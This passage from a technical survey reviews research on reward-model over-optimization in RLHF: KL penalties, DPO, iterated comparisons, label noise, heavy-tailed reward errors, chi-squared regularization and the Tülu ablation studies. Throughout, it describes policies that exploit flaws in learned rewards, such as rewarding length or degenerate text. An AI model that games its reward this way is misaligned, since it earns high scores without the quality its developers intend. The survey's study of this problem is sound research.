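To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B policy against a 1.2B proxy with several values of beta. When they plotted gold reward against KL, the runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a lower KL but didn't increase the gold reward at a given KL.

In the invented example with b = 0.40, the reward peaks at 1.79 after 20 nats. Training would reach that reward with a penalty that holds the policy at 20 nats, or with no penalty if it stopped at 20 nats. In the experiment, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but left the gold reward the same, so the proxy's scores became more misleading. The researchers left the penalty out of all their other PPO runs.

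On this evidence, the penalty helps when a policy would otherwise be trained for too long, but adds nothing for a developer who knows when to stop. That could also explain why OpenAI's labelers disliked InstructGPT models trained without the penalty, if those models had gone past their peak. A developer without a gold model can't tell when a model reaches its peak, so the penalty may still be useful.

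PPO's clipping also slows the policy's drift from the reference model. The researchers couldn't explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty. They used mostly default PPO settings and warned that their finding about the penalty could be particularly sensitive to those settings. In the 2023 replication, Coste and colleagues found that a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimization on its own also noticeably lowered performance.

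### Fresh comparisons from an unchanging judge

The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts how much fresh comparisons would help. Suppose a developer divides the total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by b · d · log k. In the example with b = 0.40, dividing the distance to the old peak into four rounds would add about 2.5 to the reward of 1.79. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expected it to fail when the rounds become very short.

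Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did run repeated rounds of comparison and training, with a 410-million-parameter policy, much smaller proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The most reliable method was to restart the policy from the SFT model each time and train the reward model on all the comparisons so far. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement leveled off after about three rounds and some over-optimization remained.

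Pooling the comparisons also gives later reward models more data, but the fourth round still did much better than the first when Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model on only the latest round's comparisons. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's gold reward fell below zero, while the fourth round's stayed positive. Each round used the same judge and the same number of labels, so the benefit came from comparing a newer policy's answers. This is cleaner evidence for fresh comparisons than Anthropic's 2022 test, though the models were far smaller.

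The formula assumes that each round starts from the previous round's policy. In the experiment, this worked worst, because a policy that had over-optimized rarely recovered. However, the experiment's rounds were long enough for over-optimization to occur, while the formula assumes that the developer starts a new round after the policy has moved only a short distance.

### Labels without mistakes

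The gold model always chose the answer it scored higher. Gao and colleagues had tried choosing at random in proportion to the predicted preference, but the results were noisier. Their experiment therefore did not directly test the effect of label quality, but it shows that over-optimization can happen even when every label is correct by the gold model's standard.

Random error alone doesn't easily explain the fall in true reward. If a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

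variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

points of true reward. With a noise variance one-third as large as the true variance, that is 0.75 points. The gain shrinks but never reverses. The researchers attributed the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, a proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

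Mistakes in the labels can add noise to the final scores, and the reward model may also learn wrong patterns from them. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues had difficulty seeing over-optimization in best-of-n, even with 12,500 answers per prompt, but it became clear once they reversed 25% of the labels. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% label noise lowered the gold reward for every training algorithm tested.

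*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared artificial judges with people. Policies trained on human labels improved and then got worse. Policies trained on labels from GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt didn't get worse, although GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. To reproduce the human pattern, the researchers used 13 differently prompted judges and reversed a quarter of their choices. The decline was strongest with both changes, but also seemed to appear with the reversed labels alone. So two sets of labels can match human choices about equally well and still differ in how far a developer can safely optimize, because one is more consistent.

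Noise in the labels doesn't seem to change how the peak reward grows with more data. Aouad and colleagues repeated their test with random choices that changed 33.6% of the labels, and the peak reward followed the same slow curve, though the fit was slightly looser. Even if the curve keeps its shape, noisy labels could still give a lower reward at every amount of data.

Not all of the proxy's errors come from its labels, either. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then used best-of-n to choose the answer whose lowest score from the five was highest. This prevented over-optimization even with 25% label noise. The errors that best-of-n had exploited must therefore have differed between the five models, even though they were trained on the same labels.

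The gold model has errors of its own. One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a rambling sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, though most people would presumably prefer the sponge. A policy that learned to exploit such errors would appear to improve in this experiment, because its gold score would rise. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same family of language models and may make some of the same mistakes, in which case people would notice a decline before the gold score fell.

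## Tests of the KL penalty since 2022

Developers penalize a policy's distance from the reference model to keep its answers close to the text the reward model was trained on, keep the writing fluent, stop the policy from settling on a single answer, and preserve the model's existing skills. The 2022 experiment with an artificial judge suggested that stopping early guards against over-optimization just as well as the penalty does. In later work, the penalty seldom raises the best quality a model reaches, but it can help preserve gains. How well it does so depends on the kind of errors in the reward.

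### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO over-optimizes even though it trains no reward model, which leaves the policy no separate score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the 2020 summarization comparisons, using seven values of beta. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those written by Reddit users. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three losses depend on the margin m between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, which is the quantity inside σ in section 1's formula for DPO. DPO's loss is −log σ(m), IPO's is (m − 1)², and SLiC's is the larger of 0 and 1 − m. Widening the margin therefore always lowers DPO's loss, whereas IPO's loss rises once the margin passes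 1.

Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL grew. Most 6.9B runs with weak constraints did best after training on a quarter of the data and then declined. IPO moved the policy less at a given beta, and its win rates declined less. At the same beta, the 1B model drifted much further than the larger ones and began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO hardly declined. A beta that works for a large model may be far too low for a small one.

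The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL, also fits these win rates. Its typical error is half that of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fits about as well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall as the KL grows, but they don't clearly favor the reinforcement learning formula over the best-of-n law.

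A likely cause is that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose two judges compare answers A and B and disagree, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is 0.69 per comparison whether the policy gives each answer 50%, or gives each 1% and puts the other 98% on an answer C that nobody judged. This is true for any value of beta, because the loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of its probabilities for A and B. DPO's beta acts only on answers in the dataset, whereas PPO penalizes drift toward C because it subtracts its penalty from the reward of answers the policy writes.

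Rafailov and colleagues reproduced the problem with a small network trained on a single comparison. Training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made both compared sequences less likely.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implied rewards tracked the win rate. A developer therefore needs an outside judge to decide when to stop training.

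When the limit on the distance was tight, the length of an answer also explained more of the change in its probability under the policy, especially in the 1B model. The researchers suspect that models with little capacity, or little freedom to change, rely on simple features such as length.

### Two algorithms with much the same reward at the same KL

PPO treats the penalty as a deduction from the reward. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, built it into the algorithm's predictions instead. Their method, KLQ, estimates the penalized reward that will follow from each possible next token as

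beta · log( pi(token) / ref(token) ) + value of the text so far

and trains this sum to match the results of the policy's own answers. Improving the prediction automatically changes the policy. Brown and colleagues proved that these updates match those of a modified PPO that also penalizes moving away from the previous round's policy.

One study compared KLQ with ordinary PPO on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's assistant conversations, using 1B Pythia models and a range of penalty coefficients. At a given KL divergence, the two algorithms got similar scores from the learned reward model. The settings had been chosen for PPO, which makes KLQ's performance more impressive, but the runs were noisy enough to hide small differences.

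GPT-4o mini judged KLQ's answers better on both datasets at every coefficient tested. Each win rate came from only 32 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders. A win rate based on 32 independent judgments would often miss the true value by 9 percentage points or more by chance. If a larger test confirmed the preference, it would show that two policies with the same learned reward and the same KL can differ in quality. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ's more principled treatment of the penalty explains the preference, but they didn't isolate that cause.

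### When a small KL allows a huge false reward

A KL penalty limits how much probability the policy can move, but whether it also limits the harm from a flawed reward depends on how common extreme errors in that reward are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as true quality plus an error and proves results for heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x.

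The proof constructs a policy that earns a large reward at almost no distance from the reference model:

1. Choose a very high score t, which the reference model's answers almost never exceed.
2. Raise the probability of exceeding t to c/t, for some fixed number c, and leave the relative probabilities of answers on each side of t unchanged.
3. The chosen answers all score above t, so the average score rises by at least about c.
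4. The KL is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p), where p was the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks toward zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the reference model's answers score above x with probability 1/x³, so one in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising that share to 1% adds 15 to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. Raising the share that scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds 15, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, Mroueh's limit implies that a gain of 15 would require at least 112 nats.

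If true quality has a light tail, it can hardly change at such a small KL. The policy then has an enormous score but is no better than the reference model. The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that PPO would find them, and a bounded reward rules them out. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit.

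Their measurements suggest that current reward models have light tails. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The highest-scoring string the researchers found in a separate search scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama's probability of writing it was about e^−1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward, and its KL divergence from Llama would be about 13 nats.

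This suggests how strong a penalty must be to keep text fluent. Always writing that string would raise the reward by 1.9 points and the KL divergence by 1,340 nats, so the penalty would outweigh the gain at any beta above about 0.0014. Anthropic's coefficient of 0.001 would be slightly too small if its rewards were on the same scale. A policy would first have to find the string, and ordinary training rarely samples anything so improbable. But OpenAI's policy produced gibberish in 2019 when trained without a penalty, which shows that training can still reach degenerate text by smaller steps.

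Independent errors of this kind can't explain over-optimization (section 5). Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores answers perfectly except for mediocre ones, with quality between −1 and 1, which receive errors with a standard deviation of 2. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large error, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise average quality above about 1. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why preference training has worked despite imperfect rewards.

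### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and original probabilities. Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that this is too weak for training on a fixed set of comparisons. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by as much as exp(R/beta). With the chi-squared term added, the limit is roughly 1 + R/beta. At R = 1 and beta = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 with the KL penalty alone and about 11 with both.

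The ratio matters because the reward model learned from answers that the reference model wrote. If the policy makes a rare answer 1,000 times more likely, it depends heavily on a score that few comparisons support. Huang and colleagues proved that the reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most about √(1 + chi-squared) times its typical error on the reference model's answers. The KL divergence provides no such general limit.

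They illustrate the difference with an artificial problem. The reference model gives a decent answer (true reward 0.5) with a probability of 50%, a common bad answer (reward 0) with 40%, and two rare answers with 5% each, one excellent (reward 1) and one bad (reward 0). About one in eight datasets of ten comparisons contains neither rare answer, so the reward model may confuse the two. The table shows the optimal policies when it does.

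| | Reference model | KL penalty, beta = 0.1 | KL penalty, beta = 0.27 | Chi-squared and KL, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent answer | 50% | 6% | 56% | 72% |
| Bad answer that the reward model rates best | 5% | 94% | 36% | 26% |
| Other answers | 45% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| KL (nats) | 0 | 2.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| True reward | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The last two policies are equally far from the reference model, but one is worse than the reference model and the other is better. The chi-squared term therefore changes where the policy moves as well as shortening the distance. It favors an answer that the reference model gives often over a rare one with a higher score. In this example, no value of beta gives the policy trained with the KL penalty a true reward above 0.34.

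With enough comparisons, the chi-squared version of DPO does almost as well as any policy whose answers the reference model covers adequately. The bound on its shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. But the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so developers can't use it to work out how many comparisons to collect. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that rewards are bounded, and that the model can represent the optimal policy. Huang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can offer an equivalent guarantee without the Bradley-Terry assumption.

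They also tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 1B Pythia model. The table gives win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o, with standard errors over three seeds.

| Beta | Passes through the data | Chi-squared version | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
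| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting (the top row), the two methods are nearly tied. The chi-squared version does better when training runs too long or beta is too small, although it also declines after four passes at the larger beta. Part of its advantage comes from the stronger penalty it applies at the same beta, and its policies did stay closer to the reference model. A comparison at matched KL would show whether the direction of movement matters as much in real models as in the artificial problem. The experiment shows that the chi-squared version works safely over a wider range of settings, but its best result is no better.

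Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extended the theory to a family of penalties and to training that collects comparisons as it goes. They proved that, for two algorithms, the gap to the optimal policy shrinks roughly as 1/T after T comparisons. The bounds contain a constant that is 1 for the KL penalty, less than 1 for KL mixed with chi-squared, and at least 1 for KL measured in the opposite direction. These results assume a Bradley-Terry judge and a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one.

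A smaller constant gives a tighter upper bound but doesn't prove that training will go better. Wu and colleagues did find smaller gaps with the mixed penalty, but in a simulation with 10 possible answers rather than a language model. In their theory, the gap is the distance from the best policy under the same penalty. That policy depends on the penalty, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a higher true reward.

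### Clipped estimates of the KL

Nobody can compute the KL of a language model exactly, because it is an average over every possible answer. Developers estimate it from sampled answers, and some of these have log-ratios so large that they destabilize training. A common remedy is to clip each log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ. (This is separate from PPO's clipping.)

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derived a bound on the error this causes when a developer estimates a policy's true penalized reward. The error has three possible sources:

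- Sampling error shrinks with more prompts and more answers per prompt, but grows with τ.
- Reward error depends on the reward model's accuracy on its training distribution, multiplied by √(1 + chi-squared). This is the same factor that appears in Huang and colleagues' analysis.
- Clipping error is at most beta times the average amount removed from the log-ratios, and no amount of extra data reduces it.

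Lowering the clipping threshold τ makes the estimate of the penalty less noisy but more biased. Tang and colleagues derived a rule for choosing τ by minimizing the upper bound, for rewards between 0 and 1. With 1,000 prompts, one answer each and 95% confidence, the rule clips the largest 19% of log-ratios. With 10,000 prompts, it clips the largest 6%. They didn't test the rule in training, and the best threshold in practice may differ because the rule minimizes only an upper bound.

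Clipping also weakens the penalty's protection against reward-model errors, because once an answer's log-ratio exceeds τ, making the answer even more likely doesn't increase its penalty.

### Training with a checked reward and no penalty

If the penalty mainly guards against a flawed reward, developers should need it less when a program can check the answer. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide some evidence for this in *RL's Razor*. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The reward recorded only whether the answer succeeded, and there was no explicit KL penalty. The models improved on the new tasks, while their scores on six older benchmarks, including general knowledge, programming and instruction following, hardly changed.

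Shenfeld and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. They proved that, under idealized conditions that include a convex set of possible policies, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy nearest the reference model among those that always pass. In the three-answer example from section 1, the reference model gives answers B and C probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. If a program accepts only those two answers, the nearest policy that always passes keeps their proportions, with 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, and lies 0.69 nats from the reference model. In general, this distance is the negative logarithm of the reference model's success rate, so it is 4.6 nats for a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts.

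Once every answer passes, a pass-or-fail reward does not favor any further change to the policy, so in theory this training preserves the variety among correct answers. But a learned score nearly always ranks one answer above the rest, and without a KL penalty the optimum is to give only that answer. Brown and colleagues also credit the penalty with preventing collapse onto a few answers, but their comparison of KLQ and PPO measured reward, KL and preference, not variety.

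The experiment doesn't show that a penalty matters more for a learned reward. That would require training with both kinds of reward, each with and without a penalty, and Shenfeld and colleagues tested only the checked reward with no penalty. Gao and colleagues had found no benefit from the penalty at a given KL, even with a flawed proxy. The safest inference is that a checked reward removes one reason for the penalty, though the program may still check the wrong thing.

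### KL and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues mainly studied why some training erases old skills. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare reinforcement learning with SFT on the same prompts. At equal performance on the new task, SFT had usually damaged the old skills more, most of all in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed a similar difference when it learned to pick up a can.

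To find out what predicted the damage, the researchers used a network small enough to train to completion many times. They first trained it to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, then retrained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies could score perfectly. The KL between the original and retrained networks, measured on the digit task alone, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

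The relationship between KL and forgetting seems to be more than a coincidence, at least in the small network. The researchers worked out which correct labels would require the smallest KL and used them for SFT. The network trained this way forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. When they instead used SFT to copy a network trained by reinforcement learning, the copy forgot roughly as much as that network. Forgetting therefore depended more on how far the outputs moved than on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning had an advantage because it learns from answers the model already gives, which tends to lead to a solution close to the original model.

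The KL divergence that best predicted forgetting is averaged over the reference model's answers, whereas the usual penalty is averaged over the policy's answers. In the small network, KL in the usual direction predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

These findings are hard to reconcile with InstructGPT, where adding pretraining text restored most of the lost benchmark scores but a much stronger KL penalty did not, perhaps because SFT had already caused some of the loss. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the KL that different runs reached and did not test a range of penalties. A small KL can be a good sign that a model has kept its skills even if strengthening the penalty is a poor way to preserve them.

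## A 2024 study that changed one component at a time

Most of the experiments so far tested one or two possible sources of the gain and used different models and judges, so it is hard to rank the sources by importance. Ivison and colleagues tested four possible sources on one model. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had gone through SFT, and changed the comparisons, the training algorithm, the reward model and the practice prompts in turn. After each change they ran the same 11 benchmarks, sorted the scores into six categories, and averaged the categories.

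### From 56.8 to 62.8

The table shows the best version at each step. All the preference training it covers used UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings.

| | Average | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 56.8 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 55.4 |
| DPO | 61.0 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 55.3 |
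| PPO, 13B reward model | 62.2 | 71.5 | 54.4 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 91.8 | 56.0 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 62.8 | 72.3 | 55.8 | 53.9 | 47.3 | 91.9 | 55.4 |
| The same, with added math and coding prompts | 62.4 | 71.0 | 54.0 | 53.1 | 48.4 | 92.7 | 55.3 |

By subtraction, DPO on UltraFeedback added 4.2 of the 6.0 points gained, switching to PPO added 1.2, and using the larger reward model added 0.6. The extra prompts lowered the score by 0.4 points. Ivison and colleagues accordingly ranked the preference data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts.

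The 4.2-point gain is the difference between preference training on a good dataset and no preference training, so it doesn't measure the effect of the data alone. But most of the gain did depend on the dataset. The researchers ran DPO on 14 datasets, and the median dataset raised the average by only 0.4 points.

The shares also depend on the order of the steps. DPO on comparisons from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, gave an average of 56.7. Switching to PPO first adds 0.6 points, and then switching to UltraFeedback adds 4.9. In the opposite order, UltraFeedback adds 4.3 and PPO adds 1.2. Both orders end at 62.2, but PPO's share is twice as large in the second because PPO helped more with the better data. Some orders are impossible, since a developer can enlarge the reward model only after switching from DPO to PPO.

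The smallest gain, 0.6 points from the 70B reward model, may be partly chance. The paper reports two averages, 62.2 and 61.7, for what appears to be the same PPO setup, and that difference is nearly as large as the gain. The researchers also lowered beta from 0.05 to 0.0325 when they used the 70B reward model, so the reward model may not account for all of the gain. The evidence for PPO over DPO is firmer, because PPO scored higher on all five datasets on which they compared the two, by 0.7 points on average. This may be because the policy learns from its own answers in PPO.

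The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much as the order. TruthfulQA is the only benchmark in the truthfulness category, and its 12.7-point rise accounts for half of DPO's gain in the average. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the SFT model scored 46, PPO with the 13B reward model 53, and PPO with the 70B reward model 58. The larger reward model therefore accounts for 5 of the 12 points gained on GSM8K, but only a tenth of the gain in the overall average.

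### Fourteen datasets

Training the same starting model with DPO on each of the 14 datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0. Three of the datasets made the model worse. The table shows results for some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Judges | Comparisons | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Visitors to the site | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
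| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Visitors to the site | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| SHP-2 | Votes on web posts | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | Hired annotators | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of several scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

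Datasets with more comparisons did not reliably produce better results. HelpSteer matched HH-RLHF with about one-seventeenth as many, and SHP-2 did worse than both with half a million. But these datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their judgments, so the 9.5-point range is not a measure of label quality. The two versions of UltraFeedback come closer to isolating the effect of the judgments because they use the same prompts and pool of answers. Averaging GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, instead of using its single overall score, added 0.7 points, as much as PPO's average advantage over DPO.

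Preference training hardly changed the models' factual knowledge. All 14 models scored between 54.7 and 55.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 55.4 for the SFT model. The large gains were in truthfulness and instruction following. Training on comparisons can teach a model to avoid a popular misconception or keep to a requested format, but it evidently isn't a good way to teach new facts.

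Chatbot Arena's low rank comes almost entirely from the safety category. The researchers suggest that the site's visitors tended to prefer more toxic answers. Without that category, the 2023 Arena data would rise from second-to-last place to fourth, and even the 2024 data would score slightly higher than the SFT model. A developer who handled safety by other means could reasonably rank these datasets differently.

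### One KL coefficient for GPT-4's approval and another for math

Ivison and colleagues also varied beta from 0.01 to 0.05. With the 13B reward model, the overall average fell sharply as they lowered beta, which weakened the penalty. With the 70B reward model, the average held up better under a weaker penalty and peaked at a lower beta. This fits the 2022 experiment with an artificial judge, where over-optimization began later with larger reward models.

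The best setting depended on the benchmark. The weakest penalty gave the highest score on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers with another model's, but it lowered the GSM8K score. GPT-4 had also supplied the labels, so optimizing the policy more strongly for the learned reward produced answers that GPT-4 rated higher. Longer training also affected the benchmarks differently. When the researchers trained the policy for three passes over the prompts with the 70B reward model, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but its GSM8K score peaked after one pass. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a minimum length, peaked after half a pass.

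### Better reward models, similar policies

The researchers improved the reward model by enlarging it from 13B to 70B parameters and by training it on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 comparisons, more than four times as many as in UltraFeedback. They tested each version on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better answer first. They also tested it by using it to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, and then trained a policy against it with PPO.

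| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

(The best-of-16 average covers only eight of the benchmarks, so it isn't comparable with the last column.)

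The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average score. Only the 70B model trained on UltraFeedback improved the average, by 0.6 points, and about 0.4 of those points came from GSM8K. The only other large change was the 70B mixture model's 5.5-point gain on AlpacaEval 2, but its losses on other benchmarks outweighed that gain.

The 70B reward model contained useful information that PPO training didn't transfer to the policy. The SFT model solved 67% of the GSM8K problems when the reward model picked the best of its 16 answers, compared with 58% for the PPO policy. On AlpacaEval 2, however, the PPO policy scored higher than best-of-16 (26.7 against 22.4).

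Some of the gap in math comes from the practice prompts. When the researchers replaced the UltraFeedback prompts with problems from GSM8K's training set, PPO with a 70B reward model raised the score to 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse on prompts from outside UltraFeedback, perhaps because it couldn't judge answers to unfamiliar questions. Matching the prompts to the test therefore helps only if the reward model can score the answers, and a general assistant has no single test to match.

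### The same plateau in two other studies

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with GLM4-9B, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They trained 9B and 32B reward models on the same mix of human preferences and labels marking whether answers to math and coding problems were correct. After SFT alone, GLM4-9B averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. PPO with four sampled answers per prompt raised this to 52.3 with the 9B reward model and 53.5 with the 32B one. With 16 answers per prompt, the averages were 53.0 and 53.6, so extra sampling narrowed the gap between the reward models from 1.2 points to 0.6. The larger reward model's advantage came from reasoning tasks. On AlignBench, a Chinese test of general answer quality, policies trained with the smaller one did better. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one had fitted noise in the human preferences.

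They also had more than 200,000 training prompts. Most of the improvement on the benchmarks came early, and the reward kept rising afterward while math and coding scores barely changed. As in the Tülu experiments, PPO gained much less than best-of-n did with the same reward models, and replacing PPO with GRPO made little difference.

Larger policies gained less. With a 32B reward model, the average improvement on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 for a 200B policy. Gains also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model was 200B, so having a reward model smaller than the policy is probably not the whole explanation. The larger policies presumably started with higher scores, which left fewer problems for training to fix, so the result is weak evidence that large models are inherently harder to improve this way.

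In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) varied the quality of both the starting policy and the reward model. They trained ten of each from Llama 2 7B on different amounts of data, then ran PPO on every pairing and had GPT-4 rate the answers to StackExchange questions. Better starting policies and better reward models both improved the results, but only up to a point.

To find out why, they showed people pairs of answers written by two of the policies. The best reward model disagreed with people's choices on about 40% of the pairs (35% in the paper's abstract), although it did much better on the dataset's own answers. Agreement with people barely changed with the reward model's size (60.5% at 7B, 60.7% at 13B and 60.4% at 70B), even though the larger models did slightly better on their separate tests. Two people would probably also disagree on some of these pairs.

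Lu and colleagues then removed the prompts on which the reward model and people disagreed, and PPO gave better results on the remaining prompts. Using an automatic filter to drop the 20% of prompts most likely to expose the reward model's errors also helped, but dropping 20% at random did not. Part of the plateau therefore came from answers the reward model misjudged. Another part may have come from short training, since each run lasted only 200 PPO steps and PPO can need much longer to benefit from a reward model.

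### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model puts answers in the right order. PPO and similar algorithms also depend on the gaps between the scores, because they raise an answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

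In the example from section 1, the reference model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, one reward model might score these answers 0, 0.5 and 1, while another scores them 0.98, 0.99 and 1 and gives low scores only to gibberish that the policy never writes. Both rank every answer correctly. The best answer scores 0.65 above the average under the first model, so training quickly raises its probability, but only 0.013 above the average under the second, so the policy barely changes.

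Razin and colleagues measured the separation by the variance of the rewards over the policy's own answers. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

1 / (variance)^(1/3)

The variance is 0.15 for the first reward model and 0.00006 for the second, about 2,500 times smaller, so the minimum training time is about 14 times longer. This minimum applies to improving the true reward as well as the learned one. It limits how fast training can improve the reward, not the best result that unlimited training could reach. But developers usually stop after one or a few passes over the prompts, partly to avoid over-optimization, so a language model trained with the second reward model may never catch up.

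Rescaling all the rewards to a common spread doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reward model can give widely spread scores to the answers in its test set but similar scores to the answers a particular policy writes. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several small Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, no reward model was best for every policy.

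In the study's main experiment, the policy was a 2.8B Pythia model, and a strong public reward model served as the true judge. The researchers trained five reward models to imitate the judge, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the judge's scores without changing their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy, yet it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes, even training directly on the judge's scores was slower than training on some of the imitations. With longer training, the imitations' advantage faded, and the true reward sometimes fell.

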